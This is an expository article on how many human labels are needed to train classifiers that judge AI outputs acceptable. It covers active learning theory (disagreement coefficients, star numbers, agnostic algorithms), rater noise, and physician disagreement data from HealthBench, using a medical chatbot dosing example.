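# How many human labels it takes to train a classifier of AI outputs: active learning, rater noise and ways to ask

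## Learning a classifier of AI outputs from human labels

An output classifier is a model that predicts whether a person would call an AI system's output acceptable. To train one, developers ask people, called raters, to label outputs "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a learning algorithm fits the model to these labels. Developers can then run the model on every output the system produces, which is more than any team of raters could label. Learning theorists have long studied how many labels a model needs, but they usually assume the labels are correct, whereas raters have limited time, make mistakes and disagree with each other.

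A parent asks a medical chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a feverish child, and the chatbot replies with the adult dose. A physician marks the answer unacceptable. The developer wants a classifier that judges answers as the physician would, so that it can be used on millions of answers no physician will read.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made about AI answers to health questions. Their task was much like the one in this example, except that each physician judged whether an answer met one stated criterion, which is a narrower question than whether the answer is acceptable overall.

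### Three uses and two kinds of mistake

Such a classifier can work as a filter, blocking answers it classes as unacceptable before they reach the user. It can also supply a training signal, scoring answers in place of the physician while the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. Or the developer can run it over a large sample of answers to estimate how often the chatbot misbehaves. HealthBench, the dataset behind the physicians' judgements, uses a language model, GPT-4.1, for measurement. Borgohain and Mariathas report that this grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time in both cases.

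A classifier makes a false pass when it accepts an unacceptable output and a false block when it rejects an acceptable one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 medical answers are unacceptable, and that the classifier passes 20 of those 100 and blocks 30 of the 900 acceptable ones. It is wrong on 50 answers, or 5%. For a filter, the 20 false passes matter most, because one in five unacceptable answers reaches a patient. The same classifier is fairly accurate for measuring the rate of unacceptable answers, because the two kinds of mistake largely cancel. It flags 110 answers, so the developer estimates a rate of 11% when the true rate is 10%.

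The classifier's errors don't cancel out when it is used to train a chatbot, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, including any kind of bad answer the classifier wrongly passes. A rare false pass can therefore become common.

A single error rate also doesn't show how rare bad outputs are. If only 10 answers in 1,000 were unacceptable, a classifier that accepted every answer would have an error rate of 1%.

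### Error, confidence and the hypothesis class

Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, gives the standard definitions. A classifier h assigns one of two labels to each output x. Its error is

err(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y),

the probability that its answer differs from the rater's label y when both x and y come from the distribution of interest. For the running example, that distribution is the stream of answers the chatbot gives to real users, together with the physicians' verdicts on them.

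The learner picks a classifier from a limited set called the hypothesis class. For example, if each answer has a risk score between 0 and 1, a very small class would contain every rule of the form "block if the score exceeds t". The lowest error of any classifier in the class is called the best-in-class error, ν. A learned classifier's excess error is its error minus ν.

A learning guarantee then means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most ε. Say ν is 3%, ε is 2% and δ is 5%. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh labels, at least 95% of the repetitions would yield a classifier with an error of 5% or less. The others could miss that target through bad luck, such as a sample that happens to contain no questions about children. The 95% confidence describes how reliably the procedure produces a good classifier, not the probability a classifier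 attaches to a particular answer.

Richer classes need more labels. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The threshold rules have d = 1 because they can pass or block any single answer, but they cannot block the lower-scoring of two answers and pass the higher. Rules that block every score inside some interval have d = 2. They can label two answers in all four ways, but with three answers they cannot block the outer two and pass the middle one.

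Realistic classes are much larger. Borgohain and Mariathas turned the text of each case into a list of 3,072 numbers, and the class of all linear rules with an offset on such lists has d = 3,073. If a learner trains on randomly drawn examples, the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to d, up to logarithmic factors, and polynomially in 1/ε.

### Choosing what to label

The pool is the set of unlabelled outputs available for labelling, such as 100,000 logged medical answers. In passive learning, the developer draws a random sample from the pool, perhaps 2,000 answers, and sends it to physicians to label. In active learning, the learner uses the labels collected so far to select which answers the physicians label next. The label complexity of either method is the number of labels it needs to reach a given ε and δ.

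In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) explained why choosing which answers to label helps when every label is correct. In the risk-score example, physicians have accepted an answer that scores 0.3 and rejected one that scores 0.6. If a threshold rule fits their judgements, the threshold must lie between those scores, so every rule still possible accepts an answer that scores 0.1 and rejects one that scores 0.9. Labelling either answer would therefore give the learner no new information.

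Labels are still informative only for outputs in the disagreement region, which Cohn and colleagues called the region of uncertainty. If this region contains a fraction α of the pool, the label of a randomly drawn output is informative with probability α. The region shrinks as learning goes on, so random labelling wastes a growing share of labels. Their method, selective sampling, draws outputs at random but asks for labels only inside the region, then recomputes the region. With threshold rules, the learner can bisect the region each time, as in binary search, and so needs exponentially fewer labels.

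### What a label costs

Selective sampling is useful when outputs are easy to get and labels are not. Cohn and colleagues had speech recognition in mind, where recordings were plentiful but took a lot of work to label. The method suits chatbots even better, because the chatbot writes the unlabelled answers itself.

Labelling can take a lot of human time. Zhu cites ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million labelled images in 22,000 categories, which took 48,940 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, more than two years to label. Medical labels may need experts' time instead. The physicians in HealthBench averaged about 327 judgements each. Each judgement covers only one criterion, so judging an answer on five criteria takes five judgements. If each took three minutes, which is a guess to give a sense of scale, the whole set would take about 3,000 hours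 of physicians' time.

A developer also cannot always keep reusing the same labels, as they could with labels for a fixed set of images. Training changes a chatbot's answers, so older labels may apply to answers it no longer gives.

### Why a classifier and a rater disagree

If the finished classifier accepts an answer that a physician calls unacceptable, the cause may be too few labels. The hypothesis class may contain a rule that handles children's doses correctly, but if the physicians had seen only three such answers, training could have produced a different rule that fit those three equally well. More labels fix this problem, and fewer are needed when the answers to label are well chosen.

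When the classifier disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. For example, the physician may have misread milligrams as micrograms. Asking several raters helps if they make mistakes independently. When each errs on 10% of answers, a majority of three errs on only 2.8%. This calculation fails when raters share a mistake, as when three physicians all learned the same outdated dose. Adding a fourth who learned the same dose won't help. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, the biases of human judges correlate strongly across time and across judges.

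Even when the labels are plentiful and correct, there may be no classifier in the class that reproduces them. For example, rules that consider only the answer's length and the drugs it names can't reproduce labels that depend on the patient's age. Theorists call data separable when some classifier in the class makes no errors, so these data are not separable. More labels only bring the learner closer to the best classifier in the class, which still makes errors. To do better, the developer has to enlarge the class or give the classifier better information. A larger class usually has a larger d and so needs more labels.

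All of this assumes that each answer has one right verdict, but physicians sometimes disagree about an answer without any of them making a mistake. Suppose they are unanimous on 80 answers out of 100 and split 60 to 40 on the other 20. A classifier that always sides with the majority will still contradict a randomly chosen physician on 40% of the contested answers, or 8% of all answers. No hypothesis class can do better, because a classifier gives one verdict per answer and the physicians give two on the contested ones. The standard definition measures error against a label drawn at random for each output, so ν includes both this floor and any extra error from the limits of the hypothesis class. Although the mathematics can treat the two as one quantity, a developer should distinguish them, because a bigger model reduces only the extra error.

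In the physicians' data, Borgohain and Mariathas count such splits in 22.5% of cases. Medical ambiguity had no detectable effect, though they had expected one. Physicians split on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was ambiguous and on 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty. They split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was badly phrased. So if the parent never mentions the child's weight, asking for it may increase agreement more than recruiting better physicians would. Most of the disagreement would remain, though, because these categories of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split.

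It is hard to say what the rest consists of. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, but this is partly because quality was measured from the same votes. A predictor trained on the 3,072 numbers did no better than chance at identifying from the text which cases would divide physicians. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data cannot separate momentary slips from lasting differences of opinion.

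### From queries to alignment

The formal study of learning by asking goes back to the 1980s. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compared several types of question that a learning program can ask an all-knowing source. In a membership query, the program asks whether one case belongs to the concept, which is the kind of question a rater answers about a chatbot's output. In an equivalence query, it asks whether an entire rule is right, and if it isn't, the source supplies a counterexample. Angluin doubted that a human expert could answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggested testing the rule on random cases instead. She assumed throughout that the program's language could express the target concept, which is equivalent to assuming separability.

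Membership queries also had a practical problem, because the program has to generate realistic cases to ask about. Angluin gave the example of X-rays of possible tumours, which would be hard for a program to simulate. Selective sampling avoids this problem by choosing among existing cases.

The simplest version of selective sampling for a neural network asks for labels on the cases where the network's own output is undecided. Cohn and colleagues tried this on a concept made up of two separate regions, after a first random sample that had missed one of them. The network was confidently wrong about the missed region, so ten further rounds of questions never asked about it. One network's uncertainty is a poor substitute for disagreement among all the classifiers that fit the labels so far. A medical classifier could fail in the same way if its first labels included nothing about, say, pregnancy.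 *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) later extended selective sampling to the agnostic setting, in which the class of classifiers being considered need not contain a perfect one.

*Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital by the researcher Paul Christiano, discusses this idea in the context of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. His example is a system that answers questions while people score its answers. He proposes training an evaluator to predict the scores, using the evaluator to train the system in parallel, and focusing human attention on the most informative cases. He proposes this because he favours methods of controlling AI that involve a lot of human feedback, and he thinks the cost of that feedback already holds back research on them. He leaves open how people should be asked for feedback, but suggests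 that comparing answers may work better than scoring them, because scores need recalibrating as the system improves.

Active learning also attracts alignment researchers for safety reasons. A learned concept of "acceptable" may fit every familiar case and fail on a new one. Asking raters about cases where the candidate concepts disagree could expose the failure before it does harm. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, from the same agenda, poses the related problem of how a system can abstain on unsafe or doubtful items while its overseer still learns as much as possible.

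Evidence on how many labels are needed comes from theorems, repeated ratings, simulations and reports from working projects. A theorem applies to every problem that meets its assumptions, so it can prove that a saving in labels is possible or that it is not, but it leaves open whether physicians meet those assumptions. Researchers test this by giving the same output to several raters, or to one rater twice, and counting how often the verdict changes. To test selection rules, they take a fully labeled dataset, hide the labels, and reveal only those the learner requests. This compares active and passive learning on the same data, but the simulation has no rater who can get tired or decline to answer. Reports from working projects include those effects, but a project that collected its labels only once cannot show how many labels random sampling would have needed.

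## What theorems promise when labels are correct and classes separable

This section assumes that every label is correct and the data are separable, so ν is zero and ε is the learned classifier's error. No group of physicians is this reliable, and other theorems cover noisy labels. But studying the perfect case helps identify the difficulties that better raters won't remove.

### A cut-off on a risk score

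Suppose the developer is again choosing among threshold rules on a risk score, and the physician rejects every answer that scores at or above a cut-off t*, which the developer doesn't know. The developer wants to be 95% sure of getting a rule with an error of at most 0.1%.

In passive learning, the physician labels m random answers and the learner picks any cut-off that fits. The resulting rule is wrong only about answers that score between its cut-off and t*. Mark off a strip of scores just below t* that holds 0.1% of all answers, and another strip of the same weight just above it. If at least one labelled answer falls in each strip, every cut-off that fits the labels lies inside the two strips, so the error is at most 0.1%. A random answer misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε. All m answers miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), and the chance that either strip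 stays empty is at most 2e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(2/δ)/ε = ln(2/0.05)/0.001 ≈ 3,689.

So passive learning takes about 3,700 labels.

An active learner can take the same 3,689 answers without labels and sort them by score. The hidden labels must be a run of "acceptable" followed by a run of "unacceptable", and the switch can come in any of 3,690 places, counting the two ends. The physician labels the middle answer. If it is acceptable, so is every answer below it, and if it is unacceptable, so is every answer above it, so one label rules out half of the places. Each further label, again on the middle remaining answer, rules out about half of what is left. Twelve labels are enough because they can distinguish 2^12 = 4,096 places, while eleven can distinguish only 2,048.

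The learner now has all 3,689 labels, 12 of them requested and the rest inferred. The developer can train their usual passive method on the full set and get exactly the same classifier as if people had supplied every label. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes binary search as a way to fill in the labels for an ordinary passive learner with few requests.

The gap widens as the target error shrinks. For an error of 0.01%, the formula gives 36,889 labels for passive learning, ten times as many as before, while binary search needs 16, four more than before. The number of labels grows in proportion to 1/ε for passive learning and log(1/ε) for active learning, a saving that theorists call exponential.

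Binary search makes the physician answer one question at a time, since each question depends on the previous answer. A developer with several physicians might prefer to collect more labels and wait less. Fifteen evenly spaced answers cut the 3,690 places into 16 groups of at most 231, another 15 cut one of those groups into pieces of at most 15, and 14 more narrow one piece to a single place. The total is 44 labels in three rounds.

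### Bad answers that could be anywhere

All of this depends on how much one label implies about other answers. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) gives simple examples in which it implies almost nothing.

Suppose the chatbot errs only for patients in one unknown range of ages. The hypothesis class then consists of rules of the form "reject if the patient's age is between a and b", which has d = 2. If we divide the ages into about 1,000 bands, each containing slightly more than 0.1% of the answers, the learner has to consider, among other rules, one that accepts everything and 1,000 that each reject a single band. A label from one band can distinguish the accept-everything rule only from the rule that rejects that band, so the learner needs a label from every band, or about 1,000 labels, to tell all the rules apart. Even if the bad band is drawn at random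 and the developer will settle for an even chance of identifying it, the learner must check about half the bands. A larger pool doesn't help, because the extra answers fall into the same bands.

Linear rules have the same problem in two dimensions. If the outputs lie around a circle, a straight line can cut off any small arc, so the learner may have to check on the order of 1/ε separate arcs. Lines through the centre are easier to learn because each cuts the circle in half. When outputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, active learning of a linear rule through the centre needs a number of labels proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, while passive learning needs d/ε. A linear rule with an offset, like the rules on 3,072 numbers, can cut off a small cap of the sphere, so the problem returns.

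When bad answers are rare, most of the labels go to finding the first one. Once the learner has it, a binary search on each side locates the two ends of the bad range, at about a dozen labels per end. If a share w of all answers falls in the bad range, finding the first one by random labelling takes about 1/w labels on average. For a 95% chance of success, the developer needs 29 labels if w is 10%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The 299 labels needed at 1% are about twelve times as many as it takes to locate both ends of the range. Asking physicians to supply a bad answer might avoid the search, but that is a different kind of question from asking them to label one.

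In the threshold example, the rarity of bad answers doesn't increase the number of labels needed, because the risk score already puts any bad answers at the top of the list. A developer whose score reliably orders answers by risk has therefore done most of the search for bad answers before collecting any labels.

Dasgupta also describes a case where a bigger pool does help. He takes the difficult circle and mixes in a tiny share τ of points from a second circle, placed so that every rule that cuts only a sliver off the first circle cuts the second in half. Binary search finds where the rule cuts the second circle, and that position gives the direction of the sliver on the first. The number of labels drops back to the order of log(1/ε), but the pool must hold at least about 1/τ outputs, possibly millions, to include any points from the second circle. Chatbot answers are cheap to generate,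 so a pool that large would be worthwhile for a developer if such revealing answers existed, but the construction doesn't show how to recognise them in real text.

Dasgupta covers all these cases with one number, the splitting index. It is based on pairs of candidate classifiers that differ on more than a share ε of outputs. While any such pair remains, the learner can't be sure of its target. A question is useful if either verdict would break up a good fraction ρ of the remaining pairs, and the splitting index is the fraction that can be achieved. It is 1/2 for thresholds and about ε for the hard age ranges. Unless the pool is enormous, any learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels for some targets. Dasgupta gives an algorithm that needs about d/ρ, up to logarithmic factors, but he calls it "hopelessly intractable" and offers it only as a proof.

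### Asking only where the candidates disagree

Cohn and colleagues' selective sampling only avoids questions whose answers the learner can already work out, without trying to find the best question. For separable data, it works as follows.

1. Start with every classifier in the hypothesis class as a candidate.
2. Take the next unlabelled output at random.
3. If all the candidates give the same verdict on it, record that verdict and don't ask the rater.
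4. If any two candidates disagree, ask the rater, then discard every candidate that gave the other verdict.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the candidates disagree on less than a share ε of outputs. Any of them will then do.

The verdicts recorded in step 3 are always right. One candidate matches the rater on every output, and correct labels never eliminate it, so any unanimous verdict from the candidates is also the rater's. The learner therefore ends up with the same labelled data as a passive learner that saw the same outputs, and it never does worse.

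A computer can't list every candidate classifier in a large class, but *A tutorial on active learning* (Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) gives a version that needs no list. For each new output, the learner trains twice on all the data so far, once with the output marked acceptable and once with it marked unacceptable. If both runs find a classifier that fits all the data, the remaining candidates disagree about the output, and the learner asks for a label. If only one run succeeds, the mark used in that run must be the right label. The training method must reliably detect when no classifier fits.

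In the threshold example, suppose half of the 3,689 answers lie on each side of the cut-off. The learner requests a label for an acceptable answer only if that answer scores higher than every acceptable answer before it. For the k-th acceptable answer in a random order, the chance of that is 1/k, so the expected number of labels on the acceptable side is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,844, or about 8.1. The unacceptable side adds the same number, so the learner needs about 16 labels on average, compared with 12 for binary search. Choosing the best question each time would therefore save only about four labels in this example.

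### How fast the disagreement region shrinks

In other classes, the algorithm may go on asking about nearly everything. Hanneke introduced a quantity in 2007 that separates the good cases from the bad ones, the disagreement coefficient θ. Let h* be the correct classifier, and let B(h*, r) be the set of classifiers that differ from h* on at most a share r of outputs. Each of them is nearly right. But they may be wrong in different places, so the region where at least two of them disagree, DIS(B(h*, r)), can be much larger than r. The coefficient measures how much larger, at worst:

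θ = sup over r > 0 of P[DIS(B(h*, r))] / r.

If a threshold rule differs from h* on a share r of answers, those answers lie between its cut-off and t*. The cut-off can be on either side of t*, so the disagreement region contains a share r of answers on each side, or 2r in total. This gives θ = 2 for any distribution of scores.

For the age ranges, let w again be the share of answers in the bad range. While r is smaller than w, a nearly right rule can only shift the two ends of the range, each by at most r in either direction, so the disagreement region has weight at most 4r. Once r reaches w, a rule can miss the true range entirely, reject a tiny range anywhere else, and still be wrong on only about w of the answers. Every age then falls in the disagreement region, and the ratio jumps to 1/w. So θ is 4 or 1/w, whichever is larger. It is 100 if the bad range holds 1% of answers, and infinite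 if the chatbot never errs.

The algorithm needs a number of labels on the order of

θ · d · log(1/ε),

where passive learning needs about d/ε. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman (2008), in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, state the bound with a power of log(1/(εδ)) in place of the single logarithm, and both versions leave out constants.

A halving argument shows where the three factors come from. Suppose every remaining candidate has an error of at most r. The candidates then disagree on at most a share θr of outputs, and all their mistakes lie inside that region, because h* is one of them. To get the error down to r/2, the learner can be wrong on at most a fraction (r/2)/(θr) = 1/(2θ) of the region. By the passive bound, about 2θd random labels from inside the region are enough. Getting from an error of 1 to an error of ε takes log₂(1/ε) halvings, and multiplying the number of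 halvings by the labels needed for each gives the bound.

Dasgupta and Langford also list values of θ for linear rules. When the data is spread evenly over a sphere and the rules pass through its centre, θ is at most √d, which gives d^(3/2) · log(1/ε) labels. For general linear rules on smoothly distributed data, θ is at most d times a constant that depends on the correct rule. That constant can be very large when the rule rejects only a tiny share of the data.

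### The worst case over all data

A developer can't look up θ because it depends on the correct rule and on how the outputs are distributed. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) analyzes the worst case over both, using a measure called the star number, 𝔰, that depends only on the hypothesis class.

A set of outputs is a star around a rule h₀ if, for each output in the set, the class contains a rule that differs from h₀ on that output and on no other in the set. One answer from each of the 1,000 age bands gives a star around the accept-everything rule. Stars are bad for active learning because, if h₀ is the correct rule, each label eliminates only one of the alternatives. The star number is the size of the largest star in the class, or infinity if there is no largest.

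Thresholds have a star number 𝔰 of 2. Moving the cut-off can change the verdict on the nearest answer on either side alone, but changing the verdict on an answer further out also changes it for the nearer one. Ranges have an infinite star number because an arbitrarily narrow range can pick out any answer by itself. Linear rules with an offset also have an infinite star number in two or more dimensions. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the rejected range must be at least w wide, the star number is finite and lies between about 2/w and 2/w + 2, which is 20 to 22 for a minimum width of 0.1.

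Hanneke and Yang prove that the best possible active learner, facing the worst data and the worst correct rule, needs a number of labels that satisfies

max{min(𝔰, 1/ε), d} ≲ labels ≲ min(𝔰, d/ε) · log(1/ε).

The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The full theorem has two more terms that tighten the bounds in special cases.

If the star number is finite, the number of labels needed grows only with log(1/ε), whatever the data look like. If it is infinite, every learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some combination of data and correct rule. Hanneke and Yang also show that almost all earlier measures, including θ and the reciprocal of the splitting index, equal the star number in the worst case over data. Most classes a developer would want to use have an infinite star number, so an exponential saving has to come from favourable data, such as data in which bad answers aren't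 too rare.

### Learning a good classifier without knowing it

Balcan and colleagues pointed out that the lower bound of 1/ε, which holds even for something as simple as a range of ages, counts the labels needed both to find a good classifier and to prove that it is good. These two tasks can require very different numbers of labels.

Finding a good classifier can take fewer labels than verifying that it is good, most clearly when the chatbot never errs. A learner that accepts every answer by default then has a perfect classifier before the physician has labelled any answers. But to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%, it needs labels for about 2,995 random answers, all of them acceptable, which is close to the number passive learning needs. Balcan and colleagues therefore distinguish the verifiable sample complexity, which is the number of labels needed to output a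 good classifier with a trustworthy bound on its error, from the true sample complexity, which is the number needed to output a good classifier without such a bound.

Their theorem on the true sample complexity covers any hypothesis class of finite VC dimension, any distribution of outputs and any passive learner. In each case, some active learner needs asymptotically fewer labels for every correct rule, apart from trivial ones that the passive learner gets exactly right after a fixed number of labels. But this active learner had to be built around the particular distribution, which a developer doesn't know. Hanneke removed that requirement in 2011 with what he calls an activizer, a procedure that turns a passive learner into an active learner with a given budget of labels. A single activizer works for all passive learners and all distributions.

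Selective sampling can't achieve this if the chatbot never errs, because a tiny bad range could still lie between any two labelled ages. The disagreement region then never shrinks, and the learner keeps asking about every answer. Hanneke's remedy is for the learner to suppose a verdict on an unlabelled answer and see what follows. For example, physicians may have accepted answers about patients aged 29 and 31. If an answer about a 30-year-old were unacceptable, every range that fits would lie between 29 and 31, so all the remaining candidates would accept every answer outside those ages. The learner records those answers as acceptable without asking. In general, it considers both possible verdicts on the chosen answer and asks about another answer only if the candidates disagree about it under both. Richer classes may need suppositions about several answers at once, but never more than d,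 by the definition of the VC dimension.

Unlike the inferences in selective sampling, these can be wrong. If the chatbot errs for patients aged 62 and no label has revealed it yet, the learner has recorded bad answers as good. The guarantee still holds because it concerns what happens as the budget grows, and with enough random labels the learner will find any range of bad answers that contains a positive share of all answers.

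Hanneke's simpler procedure for ranges uses half the label budget on randomly chosen answers. If the physician accepts them all, the procedure returns the accept-everything rule. Otherwise, it uses the remaining labels for two binary searches. Suppose 1% of answers are bad and the budget is 100 labels. The probability that the 50 random answers include no bad ones is 0.99^50, or about 60%. The procedure then returns a classifier that accepts every bad answer, and the labels it collected are identical to those it would get from a chatbot that never errs. With 1,000 labels, the probability of missing the range falls below 1%, and the binary searches have far more labels than they need.

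"Asymptotically fewer" means that, for a fixed chatbot and a fixed correct rule, the ratio of active to passive labels tends to zero as ε does. The theorem doesn't give the value of ε at which the saving begins or how large the saving is. Balcan and colleagues found exponential savings for many natural classes, including ranges and general linear rules on evenly spread data, but with a constant that depends on the unknown correct rule. They also constructed data, somewhat contrived by their own account, on which no learner achieves an exponential saving. Hanneke recommends this notion of label complexity for designing algorithms, not for predicting how many labels to request in an application. A developer deciding when to stop labeling needs other evidence, such as a test on random outputs. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) later proved that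 the general advantage of active learning doesn't depend on perfect labels, though the savings under noise take a different form.

### Large neural networks

A developer would probably build the classifier from a language model, which may have a billion or more weights. For the usual kinds of neural network, the VC dimension d grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. If d is one billion and ε is 1%, the passive bound of d/ε is 100 billion labels. Hanneke and Yang's lower bound includes d itself, so even the best active learner would need on the order of a billion labels in the worst case. HealthBench, by comparison, has about 61,000 judgements.

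The lower bound is correct, but it comes from a worst case in which no network could generalise. In that case, the network can label a billion outputs in every possible way and the correct labels follow no pattern, so a label on one output implies nothing about the rest. Medical answers do follow patterns. Two answers that recommend the adult dose for a feverish toddler resemble each other, and a network trained on one will usually treat the other the same way. The bounds also have to hold for every classifier that fits the labels, including the one that does worst on new outputs, whereas training tends to produce some of these classifiers and not others.

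Selective sampling saves no labels with a network this flexible. If the network can fit any set of labels on the whole pool, both verdicts on every unlabelled answer remain possible, no matter how many labels the learner has collected. Both training runs in Dasgupta and Langford's version therefore always succeed, so the learner asks about every answer. A larger class makes it more plausible that the data are separable, as the theorems require, but it also makes disagreement among the candidates less informative.

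A developer can shrink d by keeping the language model fixed and training only a linear rule on the numbers it produces for each answer. With 3,072 numbers and no offset, d is 3,072. If the answers spread evenly over a sphere, which is a generous assumption, θ is about √d, or 55. For an error of 0.1%, the passive formula d/ε then gives about 3.1 million labels, and the selective-sampling formula θ · d · ln(1/ε) gives about 1.2 million. For an error of 1%, the passive formula gives about 307,000 and the selective-sampling formula about 784,000, so the guarantee for active learning is weaker. The formulas omit constants, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they show that a logarithm in the bound doesn't guarantee that active learning will reduce the number of labels at error rates a developer might accept.

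Some theorists have responded by studying fixed data sources instead of the worst case. Bousquet and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, observe that the classical theory bounds only the upper envelope of the learning curves over all possible data sources, while in practice the source is usually fixed and the developer chooses how much data to collect. For passive learning on separable data, they show that the error on a fixed source can fall at only three kinds of rate: exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Rates for Active Learning*, study how the error falls with the number of labels requested in active learning. These results describe the long-run shape of the curve, so they still don't give the number of labels needed for a particular chatbot.

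Zhu notes that most guarantees for active learning rely on simple model classes and restrictive assumptions about noise. He proves nearly optimal bounds on the number of labels needed to train neural networks. To get exponential savings in labels without the noise assumptions, he has to let the classifier abstain on outputs whose class is uncertain.

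## What theorems promise when labels are noisy or classes overlap

In the threshold example, binary search found the physician's cut-off among 3,689 answers with 12 labels. Suppose the top 10% of scores are unacceptable, but the physician misreads a unit in the first answer, which is in the middle of the ranking, and wrongly rejects it. The search then rules out every cut-off above the median, including the right one. The other eleven labels are all correctly "acceptable", because every answer below the median is acceptable, so the search ends at the median. The resulting rule blocks half of all answers when it should block only 10%, so it misclassifies 40% of all answers. It still fits all twelve labels, so the error can't be detected from them.

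One such mistake among a passive learner's 3,689 labels would barely move the cut-off. In binary search, a physician who mislabels 5% of answers has a 46% chance of getting at least one of the twelve labels wrong, although a late mistake does little harm because few possible cut-offs remain. Selective sampling is just as fragile, because one wrong label can discard the best candidate.

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) asked whether this brittleness is unavoidable. Their paper, *Agnostic Active Learning*, presented the first active learning algorithm that works under any kind of noise. The number of labels it saves depends on the pattern of the raters' mistakes.

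### From random slips to no assumptions

The majority verdict on an output x is the one most physicians would give, and η(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen physician gives the other one. In the easiest noise model, η(x) is the same for every output, as it would be if raters occasionally clicked the wrong button regardless of the question.

Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, η(x) can vary but stays below a fixed level under 1/2. A physician who errs on 5% of short answers and 30% of long ones fits this model. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, showed that if the hypothesis class contains the rule that gives the majority verdict on every input, bounded noise adds little to the difficulty of active learning and the exponential savings remain.

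Exponential savings usually aren't guaranteed if the majority rule may lie outside the class. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, proved that guaranteeing them for all data with bounded noise then requires a finite star number and a limit on how many outputs any two rules in the class can disagree about. Even threshold rules fail the second requirement, because any number of possible scores can lie between two cut-offs.

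In the next model, named after Tsybakov, η(x) can come arbitrarily close to 1/2, but outputs that split the physicians almost evenly have to be rare. For some constants C and β, and every t > 0,

P(η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t) ≤ C · t^β.

This describes raters who are reliable on clear cases but unsure near the boundary. Few physicians would accept an adult dose for a toddler, but they might disagree about a dose at the top of the recommended range.

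Suppose, for example, that risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each answer's score is exactly the share of physicians who would reject it. The best cut-off is 0.5. A cut-off of 0.51 contradicts the majority only on answers where the split is between 50–50 and 51–49, so its excess error ε is only 0.01%. But to place the cut-off that accurately, the learner has to recognise a 51–49 split, which takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 labels. A passive learner needs about 100 times as many, because only about one random answer in 100 scores that close to the cut-off. Active learning therefore still needs far fewer labels, but the number now grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε). *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) cites a proof that some polynomial growth is unavoidable under Tsybakov noise.

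The agnostic case assumes only that the labelled outputs come independently from one fixed distribution. Physicians may make mistakes, split evenly or share a false belief, and the hypothesis class may contain no rule that matches their verdicts. Kääriäinen showed that this last problem is enough to prevent exponential savings, even when every label is correct. For example, suppose the class contains only two rules, one that passes every answer recommending ibuprofen and one that blocks every such answer. The physicians all agree on each answer, but they decide by the patient's age, which neither rule uses. If they reject 51% of the ibuprofen answers, blocking is the better rule, but the learner again needs on the order of 10,000 labels to tell 51% from 49%. Asking more physicians about each answer won't help, because they already agree.

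### Discarding a candidate only on strong evidence

Balcan and colleagues called their algorithm A², for "agnostic active". In each round, the learner draws random outputs from the disagreement region, asks for their labels, and counts each candidate's mistakes. It then computes lower and upper bounds on each candidate's error rate, wide enough that all the bounds hold at once with high probability. It discards a candidate only if its lower bound is higher than another's upper bound.

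Say the learner has 200 labels and the bounds extend 10 percentage points either way. The best candidate made 10 mistakes, so its error rate is between 0% and 15%. A candidate with 60 mistakes has an error rate between 20% and 40% and is eliminated, because even 20% is above the best candidate's range. A candidate with 24 mistakes has an error rate between 2% and 22% and stays for now, because the ranges overlap. A single misread unit moves an estimate by half a point, which can't eliminate the best candidate unless the bounds have failed.

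Once the discards have halved the disagreement region, the learner starts a new round with fresh labels from the smaller region. All the remaining candidates agree outside it, so they make the same mistakes there, and labels from inside are enough to compare them. The comparison gets more precise as the region shrinks. If the region holds 10% of outputs, knowing the error rates inside it to within 10 points is enough to compare candidates to within 1 point overall. The learner stops when this overall uncertainty is at most ε.

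Finding a good classifier can take fewer labels than estimating its error, as it can with perfect labels. When labels are noisy or classes overlap, this is because the learner never measures the mistakes that all the candidate classifiers share outside the region where they disagree.

For threshold rules, the lecture slides *Active Learning* give two results for A². They depend on ν, the error rate of the best cut-off, and ε, the target excess error. If ν is below ε/16, A² needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels, as with perfect labels. If ν is above ε, it needs on the order of ν²/ε². If ε is 1%, the first result applies only when the best cut-off errs on fewer than one answer in 1,600. Few developers can expect labels that clean, particularly since ν includes all the disagreement among physicians.

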